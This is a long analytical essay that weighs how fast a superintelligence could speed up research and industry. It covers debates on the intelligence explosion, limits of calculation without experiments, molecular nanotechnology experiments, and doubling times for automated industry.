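In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and a set of tools. Nobody can therefore raise it without limit just by improving the brain, he argued, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't raise the output of a whole factory line. He pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world, and concluded that our environment, not our brain, is the bottleneck.

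Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He argued that all humans have nearly the same brain, so the differences between them reveal little about what a very different mind could do. Similarly, the fact that even the smartest chimpanzees can't build rockets doesn't mean that humans can't. He agreed that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but denied that it must need a lot. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days by playing against itself.

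The chimpanzee comparison refutes Chollet's argument from IQ, but the Go example supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. The rules of Go fit in a few lines of code, so AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games inside a computer. Each game was a perfect experiment that needed almost no resources, so s in the speed-up formula was close to zero. Chollet could say that the environment mattered here too, and that it happened to be very easy to simulate. Nobody has a perfect simulation of the human body that is as easy to run.

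Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments, AI progress might go only 50 times faster. He also guesses that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up today's research by at most a factor of 5. If both guesses are right and that factor is 5, the speed-up formula implies that thinking takes up 98% of a project and computing 80%, which is impossible because the shares add up to more than 100%. The guesses fit together only if fast thinkers can get by with less computing. Yudkowsky does expect them to run smaller experiments, so he is in effect assuming that they would redesign the slow steps.

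Chollet wrote that science advances at a steady pace despite all its new tools. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent decades, but blamed human bureaucracies for slowing research. If Yudkowsky is right, a superintelligence could avoid that slowdown by organising research better. If the cause is instead that the easier ideas have already been found, as data from Bloom and his co-authors suggest, a superintelligence would face the same problem.

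### Could AI research sustain its own acceleration?

Fishing out is also an objection to Good's intelligence explosion. A better AI might design a still better one, but each improvement could be harder to find than the last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such diminishing returns, along with bottlenecks and physical limits, count against a long period of accelerating self-improvement, and that defenders of the hypothesis haven't given strong enough reasons to expect one. His critique is a much bigger problem for MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario than for their conservative one, which has no self-improvement loop and already includes diminishing returns.

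Most technologies that help with their own improvement don't make that improvement accelerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959. It presumably helped Xerox's engineers work a little faster on the next photocopier, but the effect faded almost at once. They give AI software a roughly even chance of driving its own accelerating progress.

AI researchers are similarly divided. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them about the argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research. The typical respondent gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. Earlier surveys going back to 2016 found similar results.

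Cunningham and colleagues work out the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the supply of people and chips stops growing. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve by 1%

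If the product is above one, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. If it is below one, progress slows again unless the number of people and chips keeps growing.

They estimate the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this scale the third quantity is about 6.5, so the product is above one if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

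The available evidence suggests an effect smaller than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 2026) scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), which was released when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the staff's estimate is very likely too high.

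However, the 15% threshold is sensitive to its inputs. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold. At tenfold, with all else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. At 2.5-fold, one estimate for the largest models, it rises to about 18%. Faster growth in research effort would also raise the threshold. That effort may now be more than tripling each year, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

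A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. With a 9% gain per point, the product is about 0.56. In the model, algorithms would then eventually improve more than twice as fast as they would without AI's help, as long as the supply of people and chips kept growing at its usual rate.

### More code, but not as many more products

Companies can measure AI's effect on individual tasks more easily than its effect on progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model beat human researchers 64% of the time in a comparison of research decisions, up from 50% for 2025 models.

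Yet Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress that it could attribute to AI. This could still fit with the fourfold productivity gain its staff estimate. By the speed-up formula, if AI makes part of the work four times faster and the whole goes less than twice as fast, more than a third of the work hasn't sped up. The staff's estimate may also be wrong.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap in software development. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%. If coding became 2.8 times faster, the formula implies that about 64% of the work behind a release didn't speed up. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases to only about 56% above their pre-AI level. But coding activity may overstate the gain in speed, because programmers with AI tools may produce more code than a task needs. In that case,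 the share of work that didn't speed up was also smaller than 64%.

AI may also be solving the easier problems first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. Progress is fast until the remaining apples are too high for the robot, and then it depends on people again. A more capable AI is like a taller robot, which can reach more of the apples on the tree but doesn't increase their number.

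METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already worked on the problem heavily, and The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. But METR also estimated that people need about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain, so $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of only about 4%. The models' small contributions are therefore weaker evidence of poor research ability than they seem.

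### How much carries over to superintelligence?

All of these measurements concern AI systems that work alongside people. The part of the work that didn't speed up includes people reviewing code, fixing errors and deciding what to build, all of which a superintelligence could do itself. It also includes waiting for training runs to finish and for users to try a product, which a superintelligence could shorten only by finding a way to need less training and testing. The software data don't separate these two kinds of delay, so they can't show how large s would be for a superintelligence.

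Suppose that AI currently can't do 64% of the work behind a software release, and that human review and decisions make up 59 of those 64 percentage points. If a superintelligence took over the human work and did everything it could 1,000 times faster, the share it couldn't speed up, s, would be 0.05, and releases would come about 20 times faster. If human work made up only 14 of the 64 points, s would be 0.5 and the speed-up would be about 2. Both splits are invented, but they fit the observed rise in releases equally well.

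The 9% estimate is similarly limited because it averages over a short stretch of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The effect could shrink again if data or computing power for experiments ran short. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors say they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

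A self-sustaining loop also might not be obvious once it had begun. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI progress can start to amplify itself before it visibly accelerates, and it can also be fast without amplifying itself. Laboratories that share their improvements can together form a self-amplifying system even if none of them would be one alone, so the loop might not show up in data from a single company.

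Even a strong feedback loop in AI research might leave other fields behind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. They expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, because a computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm works. They imagine breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields. Superintelligence would have the broad capabilities too, since it is by definition better than people at nearly all cognitive work. But it would usually still need a laboratory to find out whether a new drug or alloy works.

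## How much can be worked out without experiments?

A superintelligence would need fewer laboratories if it could calculate the results of experiments. Physicists know the laws that govern ordinary matter, and an AI can learn them from textbooks. In principle, it could solve equations to find out whether a new alloy is strong or whether a drug binds to its target.

Three things can limit how much can be worked out without experiments. The calculation may need more computing power than anyone has. The answer may depend on facts about a particular object that nobody has measured. The object may also behave chaotically, so that small errors in the starting measurements grow until the prediction is useless. A more intelligent system can find methods that need less computing power and can learn more from existing data, but it can't recover a fact that the data don't contain.

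### Why known equations can be too expensive to solve

High-quality quantum simulations can take days or weeks even on supercomputing clusters, according to *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Titotal explains the problem using the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. The width of the gap determines properties such as the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb.

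An exact calculation has to cover every combination of positions the electrons could take. On a grid with ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, and each additional electron multiplies the number of combinations by 1,000. For a salt crystal with 28 electrons, titotal gets 10^84 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer with a million times more memory could handle only two more electrons.

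Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular approach, density functional theory, works with the overall density of electrons instead of tracking every combination. Nobody knows the exact form of one term in its equations, so physicists have to approximate it. The faster method in titotal's example treats the electrons as if they were spread evenly, and its computing time rises with roughly the third power of their number. GW, a more accurate method, more carefully describes how electrons affect each other, and its computing time rises with roughly the fourth power. Titotal assumes the faster method takes one minute for 100 electrons on a computer with 128 processor cores.

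| Electrons | Cheap method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Simulating ten times as many electrons takes 1,000 times as much computation with the faster method and 10,000 times as much with GW. These figures are rough because titotal ignores other differences in how much computation the two methods need.

A computer a million times faster would cut the 19,000 years to about a week. Accuracy is the harder problem, because a faster computer doesn't reduce a method's errors. The less demanding method often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. GW does much better, but in a 2006 comparison that titotal cites, its best version still missed the gap of diamond by 8% and that of zinc oxide by 11%.

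Titotal concludes that no current technique can guarantee an error below 1% for an arbitrary material, and doubts that anyone can be sure a superintelligence would find one. This seems right, but engineers rarely need such a guarantee. They usually need one good material, and can look for it among those that are easy to calculate. They can discard most of a thousand candidates with a rough simulation and most of the rest with a better one, then make the last few in a laboratory and measure their band gaps with a lamp and a spectrometer. Better calculations would save a lot of experiments, but someone would still have to test the last few candidates.

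Machine learning has made such calculations much faster and, for some molecules, more accurate. Meta's Open Molecules 2025 dataset contains more than 100 million density functional calculations, and a model trained on it can estimate a molecule's energy thousands of times faster than a new calculation. However, the model also learns the errors of the method that produced the data. Microsoft's Skala, also from 2025, reduces this problem by learning the unknown term from slower, more accurate calculations. For small molecules, its typical error in energy is about 0.04 electronvolts, and it takes close to the same computing time as a fast method. For comparison, breaking one of the carbon bonds discussed below takes about five electronvolts. Both projects deal with molecules, so neither shows that anyone can now calculate the band gap of an arbitrary crystal to within 1%.

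### Facts that nobody has measured

Even an exact solution would only describe the object someone specified. Titotal gives the example of a block of silicon, whose band gap depends on its temperature, pressure and impurities. A physicist who doesn't know these can't calculate the gap precisely, however good the method is.

Information theory sets an exact limit on what can be worked out from data. A random password of ten lower-case letters and digits has 36^10 possible values, so it takes about 52 bits of information to specify it. If an AI's data have no connection with the password, its first guess has a one in 3.7 million billion chance of being right, however long it thinks. But most real passwords aren't random, and an AI that knows how people choose them would do far better. How much a superintelligence could infer depends on how many clues the data contain, and people may be overlooking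 most of them.

Yudkowsky makes the best-known case that much can be worked out without experiments in "That Alien Message", a 2008 story. A civilisation of very clever people discovers that it lives in a simulation, and that the beings outside think much more slowly. From a few images of the outside world, they work out its physics, and later enough of its biology to take it over. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

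Three frames shot at thirty frames a second would show the apple falling about a centimetre further in the second interval than in the first, so an observer who knew the scale could work out its acceleration. Newton's and Einstein's theories differ here by roughly one part in a billion, which over a centimetre is less than the width of an atom and too small for a webcam to detect. Titotal has also argued that three frames wouldn't be enough to deduce either theory. A superintelligence might well think of general relativity, but physicists needed other evidence to prefer it, such as the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight near the Sun.

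An AI that has read the internet already has the evidence that astronomers collected and published. Missing facts are a bigger problem for inventions, because nobody has data on how a machine behaves if nothing like it has ever existed.

### Chaos, and how close people are to the limits

Some researchers think unpredictability limits how much intelligence is useful. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala 2016) illustrates their argument with weather forecasts. Forecasters have a limited number of measurements, and every initial error grows the further ahead they predict. For many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements.

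Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Halving the initial error then adds two days to the forecast, and making it a thousand times smaller adds only about twenty. This would be true even for an AI that understood the atmosphere perfectly.

Sotala accepts that these limits are real but sees no reason to think people are close to them. He cites the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run. Its best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did 100 days ahead, although they had no special expertise in most of the questions. Sotala also cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people's mental simulations tend to involve only about three causes and six steps. Computer models can already include tens of thousands of variables, though combining different kinds of knowledge in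 one model is harder.

Another of his examples is weather forecasting, which was mostly guesswork until modern meteorology. This supports his point that better theory can make a subject more predictable. But forecasters also needed weather balloons, satellites and a worldwide network of stations, so the example shows how much a better theory can depend on new instruments.

Sotala concludes that the limits to prediction hardly restrict what AI could do in practice, and that an AI might even become a dominant actor within days or weeks. The forecasting tournament is decent evidence that people could make much better use of the facts they have. It is weak evidence about inventions, because participants only had to predict things such as whether a president would still be in office by a certain date, not design anything.

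Chaos matters less in engineering than in forecasting, because engineers can choose what to build. Aircraft fly reliably even though nobody can predict every swirl of air around a wing, because designers pick shapes whose lift barely depends on individual swirls. A superintelligence could similarly choose designs that are easy to predict, if any exist for the job.

### When skill looks impossible

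People are also poor judges of what a more skilled mind could do with the same data. In his 2025 essay *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, Scott Alexander gives the example of a chimpanzee that might feel safe from humans in a tree because it can't imagine a helicopter. A superintelligence might have options that are equally hard for us to imagine. Alexander says he first felt like the chimpanzee when he watched OpenAI's o3 model play GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a photo was taken.

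He tested o3 with one picture from Google Street View and several old photos of his own that weren't online. From a picture of rocks and the flag of an imaginary country, o3 correctly named a spot near Gorak Shep in Nepal. It placed a featureless plain in the right region, on the border of Texas and New Mexico, though its exact guess was about 110 miles off. But it wrongly placed a Californian dormitory room in Ohio, a close-up of a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest, and the house with that lawn in Minnesota.

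Human experts can seem just as uncanny. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* describes how Trevor Rainbolt, a GeoGuessr champion, recognised Indonesia from a photo of nothing but blue sky. In *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, Alexander says that he can't tell how selective Rainbolt's clips are, and that Rainbolt attributed one such guess to luck.

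These results fit the limit on missing facts. The rocks and the plain contained clues that most people can't read, but the lawn probably contained too few for anyone. Alexander was somewhat reassured that o3 seemed to use cues people can understand, such as vegetation and the colour of the sky, though he wondered whether every astonishing ability looks ordinary once someone has explained it. o3 could use these cues only because it had learned from a vast number of pictures and descriptions that people had put online.

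AlphaFold is a better example because it solved a scientific problem. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and simulating the folding from the laws of physics takes an enormous amount of computing power. Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict these shapes without planet-sized computers. They had assumed that prediction required this kind of simulation. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of the shapes about as accurately as laboratories can measure them, without simulating the folding.

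But AlphaFold depended on experiments. It learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had measured over half a century, and from comparisons between related proteins in different species. A superintelligence may find similar shortcuts wherever people have collected a lot of data. For structures that nobody has made, it would have to collect the data first or rely on calculation.

### Mathematics needs no laboratory

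The three limits don't apply to mathematics in the same way. Proving a theorem doesn't depend on unmeasured physical details such as impurities, and a computer can check a proof within minutes. In the speed-up formula, the share of the work that has to wait for physical processes is therefore close to zero.

AI has therefore gone furthest in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Lean checks only the proof, so mathematicians also have to confirm that each formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Until they have gone through the collection, nobody knows how many correct and interesting theorems it contains.

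Even if most of the manuscripts prove correct, the success won't carry over directly to engineering. OpenAI says the same model produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A correct theorem about these equations could be a great achievement and still not extend weather forecasts by a day, because forecasters would have the same measurements.

### Drexler's designs and Smalley's objections

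Molecular nanotechnology is a useful test of how far theory can get ahead of experiment. Its supporters have published detailed designs for more than thirty years, and for most of that time they had almost no experimental results.

In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler used known physics to design gears, bearings, computers and robot arms between a few millionths and a few thousandths of a millimetre across, most made of diamond or similarly stiff materials. Chemists ordinarily mix molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler's machines would instead build products by mechanosynthesis, pressing molecules together at chosen points so that bonds form exactly where the designer wants them.

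The Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose network of researchers that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in 2000, proposed to combine such machines into a factory that might fit on a desk. It would turn simple fuels such as natural gas or propane into computers, medical robots and consumer goods. The network identified four requirements: reliable mechanosynthesis with diamond, programmable assembly of the parts, millions of assembly lines working in parallel, and software to design it all.

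Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that molecular assemblers were impossible. His "fat fingers" objection was that an atom's behaviour in a reaction depends on all its neighbours, so an assembler would have to control every one of them, and there isn't room for that many manipulators. His "sticky fingers" objection was that atoms would bond to the manipulator and not release. He also calculated that a single assembler making a billion bonds a second would need about 19 million years to produce about 30 grams of material. A useful factory would therefore need enormous numbers of assemblers, which would probably have to build each other.

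Drexler and several colleagues replied that an assembler doesn't need fingers. A tool could hold a reactive molecule by an ordinary chemical bond and bring it to the right place to react. Enzymes already work by positioning molecules, and so do the ribosomes that build proteins in every living cell. Smalley answered in 2003 that enzymes need water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to use, and that pushing two molecules together isn't enough to make them react as intended. Drexler said his machines would work without water or enzymes.

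Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can build complicated products from instructions, but they join a small set of building blocks in water, which is quite different from building with diamond in a vacuum. The debate between Drexler and Smalley stalled there because neither had an experiment to point to. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council, which the Nanofactory Collaboration quotes, found it hard to predict the speed and error rates of such systems reliably, and recommended experiments.

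### The plan for nanofactories by 2030

The collaboration planned to achieve mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly and parallel production by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030, according to titotal. It missed the 2023 target by a wide margin.

Most of its work was theoretical. By 2007 its members had analysed 65 reaction sequences and nine tools for building diamond, related carbon structures and the tools themselves. Titotal examines an earlier study of a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The calculations showed that the pair would readily bond to the surface, but that when the tool pulled away, it took less energy to pull the pair off than to leave it behind. In simulations, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed four times out of five, and a version with silicon failed every time.

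A later paper reported that a more advanced simulation of the germanium tool succeeded every time, whereas the earlier simulation had succeeded 20% of the time. Titotal finds this surprising, since the carbon would always have to end up in the higher-energy state, but admits to not knowing enough about how such simulations treat mechanical force. Without an experiment, it was hard to know which simulation to believe.

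The one experimental group in the collaboration couldn't settle the question. Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham told titotal that his team worked on diamond for ten months and got only a few blurry images. On silicon, a blunted microscope tip is fairly easy to restore by applying a voltage or pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to take the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare. The team moved to silicon, where it operated a tiny mechanical switch, but it never placed a carbon atom on diamond.

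In 2023, titotal called the field "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories would take at least another sixty years at the then-current rate of research, if they ever came. That judgement was reasonable at the time, but the field has since revived.

### Carbon atoms on silicon

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has now published three preprints on mechanosynthesis. Freitas and Merkle are among the authors of each.

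In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, a sharp tip moves over a flat surface, and researchers rarely know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. This was a problem in earlier experiments. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company solved it by swapping the two sides. The moving probe ends in a flat piece of silicon, and tall molecules of known structure stand on the surface below it. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip that images the probe and can also react with it. To remove a chosen hydrogen atom, the team switched off the voltage, moved the probe towards a molecule in steps smaller than an atom's width, and pulled back. This worked in 27 of 28 trials.

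Next, the company added atoms, as reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026). The team covered the silicon with hydrogen, then removed two hydrogen atoms to create a reactive site. A molecule with a pair of carbon atoms at its top end placed the pair there in 184 of 197 attempts. The team drew an X with nine pairs and lengthened some pairs into four-carbon chains, a structure that nobody had reported before.

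Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same kind of molecule on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. Often it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. They then redesigned the molecule to remove silicon atoms.

| Operation | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
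| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Complete a second four-carbon chain beside the first | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove one silicon atom with the redesigned molecule | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

These results, if other laboratories confirm them, largely answer Smalley's fat-fingers objection for the reactions in the table. A single molecule moving straight up and down was enough, because the crystal held the neighbouring atoms in place. Sticky fingers were a real difficulty, but better design can sometimes overcome it. On the prepared surface, the carbon detached from the tool 93% of the time.

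A nanofactory is still very far away. These experiments took place at 4 to 77 degrees above absolute zero, on silicon instead of diamond. Each molecule delivered its carbon only once, while a factory would have to reload its tools and reuse them.

It would also need far fewer errors. At a success rate of 93% per step, a structure that takes 100 steps would come out perfect about one time in a thousand. The collaboration's proposed medical robots contain many billions of atoms. To have an even chance of getting a billion steps right, a machine could make no more than about one error in 1.4 billion steps, roughly a hundred million times lower than today's error rate. Correcting mistakes along the way would allow a higher error rate, and Blue and colleagues have begun to do this by removing stray silicon atoms.

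### What would a far more capable researcher have done differently?

A superintelligence would probably have avoided diamond. Moriarty set out many of the practical difficulties in a debate with a supporter of nanotechnology in 2004, four years before the experiments began. The theorists optimised tools for a surface that experimenters could hardly see. A researcher who knew both the theory and the laboratory work thoroughly might have started with silicon and saved years.

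Low funding was also a major reason for the slow progress. The collaboration values its members' time and equipment at about $200,000 a year from 2001 to 2007 and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010. That is less than $4 million in a decade, so the missed deadlines are poor evidence of how hard the technology is.

Predicting the reactions would have been harder, even for a much better theorist with today's methods. When the probe pulls away after a carbon pair has attached to the silicon, the carbon stays on the surface if its bond to the tool breaks, and stays on the tool if its bond to the silicon breaks. Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 electronvolts for the bond to the tool and 5.139 for the bond to the surface. Those strengths imply that the carbon should usually have stayed on the tool, but in the experiment it usually stayed on the surface. The difference of 0.06 electronvolts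 is only slightly larger than Skala's typical error for small molecules, so a small mistake in the calculation can reverse the prediction.

The team's more detailed simulation of the whole movement did produce the observed result, but it appeared together with the experiment, so it wasn't a prediction made in advance.

Theoretical predictions were much more reliable when the margin was larger. Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which made the tool's bond about 0.3 electronvolts stronger than the bond to the surface. They also shortened the molecule's legs. They expected the new tool to keep its carbon and pull out silicon atoms, and it did so in every trial. This supports Drexler's approach, in which an engineer picks designs with margins wide enough that errors in the theory don't matter. A superintelligence could search through far more designs for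 ones with wide margins, but it might not find one for every step, and a single unreliable step would make the whole factory unreliable.

Some surprises would remain. While trying to build two four-carbon chains side by side, Cowie and colleagues repeatedly got the same unintended structure. They offer two explanations and say they need further work to distinguish between them. A superintelligence might immediately think of an experiment that would settle the question, but someone or something would still have to carry it out.

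A superintelligence could also begin with biology. Yudkowsky and Drexler have both suggested using proteins to build the first generation of machines, which would then build stiffer ones. Cells already copy themselves, and AlphaFold has made proteins easier to design. Titotal doubts that starting with biology helps with the later stages, because a floppy biological machine would hold a tool less steadily than a computer-controlled microscope does. The biological route would provide many machines early on, but the difficult step to stiff materials would remain.

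Whichever route a superintelligence took, it would have to show that its machines were reliable. The redesigned tool's 163 successes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 2%. To show by testing alone that a step fails less than once in a million times, a laboratory needs about three million successes without a failure. At one attempt a minute, that would take one microscope almost six years. A thousand microscopes could do it in about two days, but they would have to be built first.

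## How fast could automated industry grow?

Today's industry could build a thousand microscopes within months, but many projects in long-range forecasts need far more material than it can supply. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has sketched an unusually light solar power system. Using it to supply a petawatt, about 55 times the power the world uses now, would take about 880 million tonnes of copper. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year, and at that rate the copper alone would take about 38 years to mine. A better design might need less copper, but it would still need mines, smelters and factories.

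If copper output doubled every year, producing the same 880 million tonnes would take less than five years. Industry can't sustain that growth at present because it can make more excavators but not more people to drive them. In an industrial explosion, it would also make robots to do the work. Some factories would make motors, others steel or chips, and the whole network would grow together, so no robot would have to build another by itself.

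Serious estimates of how long automated industry could take to double in size range from days to more than a year. A thousandfold expansion would take less than five months if it doubled every two weeks, and ten years if it doubled every year.

### From AI managers to tiny machines

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe three stages of growth in *The industrial explosion*, which they call a rough research note. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and advising them as they work. In the second, robots replace the workers. In the third, very small machines build a wide range of products and copy themselves much faster than large machines could.

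They estimate that the first stage would bring a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. Better-directed workers would produce twice as much, better-run firms would produce three times as much, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve, which they round down to ten.

Tenfold is probably too high. The gains overlap, since some firms are better run partly because they have better workers. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series, Binder reports that US manufacturing plants near the top of their industry get about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He thinks better management and technology could close only about a third of this gap. Ten times the output would also require ten times as much from each machine, or many more machines. Running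 every plant without a break would only roughly double what the existing equipment produces.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots would at first double in number about once a year. One of their two methods compares the annual output of US manufacturing with the value of its buildings and machines. The note gives these as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion for 2022, citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), but both figures must be in trillions. American manufacturing employs about 13 million people, so $2.6 billion would be only $200 of output per worker per year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also uses BEA data to put the value of all private equipment and structures in the country at about $27 trillion. The error doesn't change the result, which depends only on the ratio.

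At that ratio, factories need about two years to produce their own value, or 1.4 years to double if each new machine immediately starts making more machines. Davidson and Hadshar expect better control by AI to shorten this to a year or less. The ratio leaves out the mines and power plants that supply the factories, and these would have to double too.

The other estimate starts with the cost of a humanoid robot, about $100,000. If the robot worked day and night and was twice as productive as an average worker, it could do work worth $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. But growth would also require new robot factories, which are expensive to build quickly. Including that expense, and the savings from cheap AI designers and managers, again gives a doubling time of about a year. Elsewhere in the same appendix, the authors conclude that early doublings would take "a few years",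 so a year is the optimistic end of their range.

Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar find that in most industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and five times. If the number of robots doubles in a year at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, fifteen doublings take less than six years. By the end there are 33,000 times as many robots, and their number doubles every eleven days. If the pattern continued, their number would become infinite after six years, so some limit must stop the acceleration first. A reader of *The industrial explosion* argued that costs should fall faster when more intelligent engineers learn from each round of production. This seems likely, but it would only mean that growth reaches the limit sooner.

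Davidson and Hadshar take their limit from biology. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Both animals have brains, so they are at least complex enough to behave flexibly. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

However, flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, while an automated economy would have to start from ore, air and sunlight. Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a closer comparison. It grows from light, water, air and minerals, and can double in two or three days. Some algae can double in only a couple of hours. But as Binder points out, algae can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances. These organisms show that small, soft things can copy themselves quickly from raw materials, but not that an economy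 with steel mills can.

Size seems to matter for machines too. An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that making everything in a machine shop five times smaller would cut its doubling time to about five weeks, because most industrial processes speed up as the equipment shrinks.

### Growth rates from input-output tables

Binder's series includes every industry, so it doesn't leave out mines and power plants. He uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Each column lists what one industry needs to make its product. The column for cars, for example, lists how many dollars' worth of steel, electricity, glass and other inputs go into a dollar's worth of cars. Other tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

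An economy with only one product shows how these tables imply a growth rate. Suppose that making one unit a year uses up *a* units as materials and requires *k* units of equipment, of which a share *d* wears out each year. If the economy reinvests everything left over, it grows at the rate

g = (1 − a − dk) / k

With a = 0.5, k = 0.6 and d = 0.1, there are 0.44 units left over each year to add to 0.6 units of equipment, so g is about 0.73 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by this growth rate, or about eleven months.

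Binder's 2017 US tables cover 398 industries, so *a*, *k* and *d* become large tables. A computer uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries in which everything can grow together fastest. Machinery makes up 17% of output in this mix, compared with 1% in the United States today. Robot manufacturing and data centres together make up only about 2%.

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that AI and robots can do every job but that no other technology improves. It adds one complication at a time, so each row in the table below includes everything in the rows above it. The emergency schedule is like wartime production, with factories running day and night except for maintenance.

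| Included in the calculation | Doubling time, emergency schedule | Doubling time, factories never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

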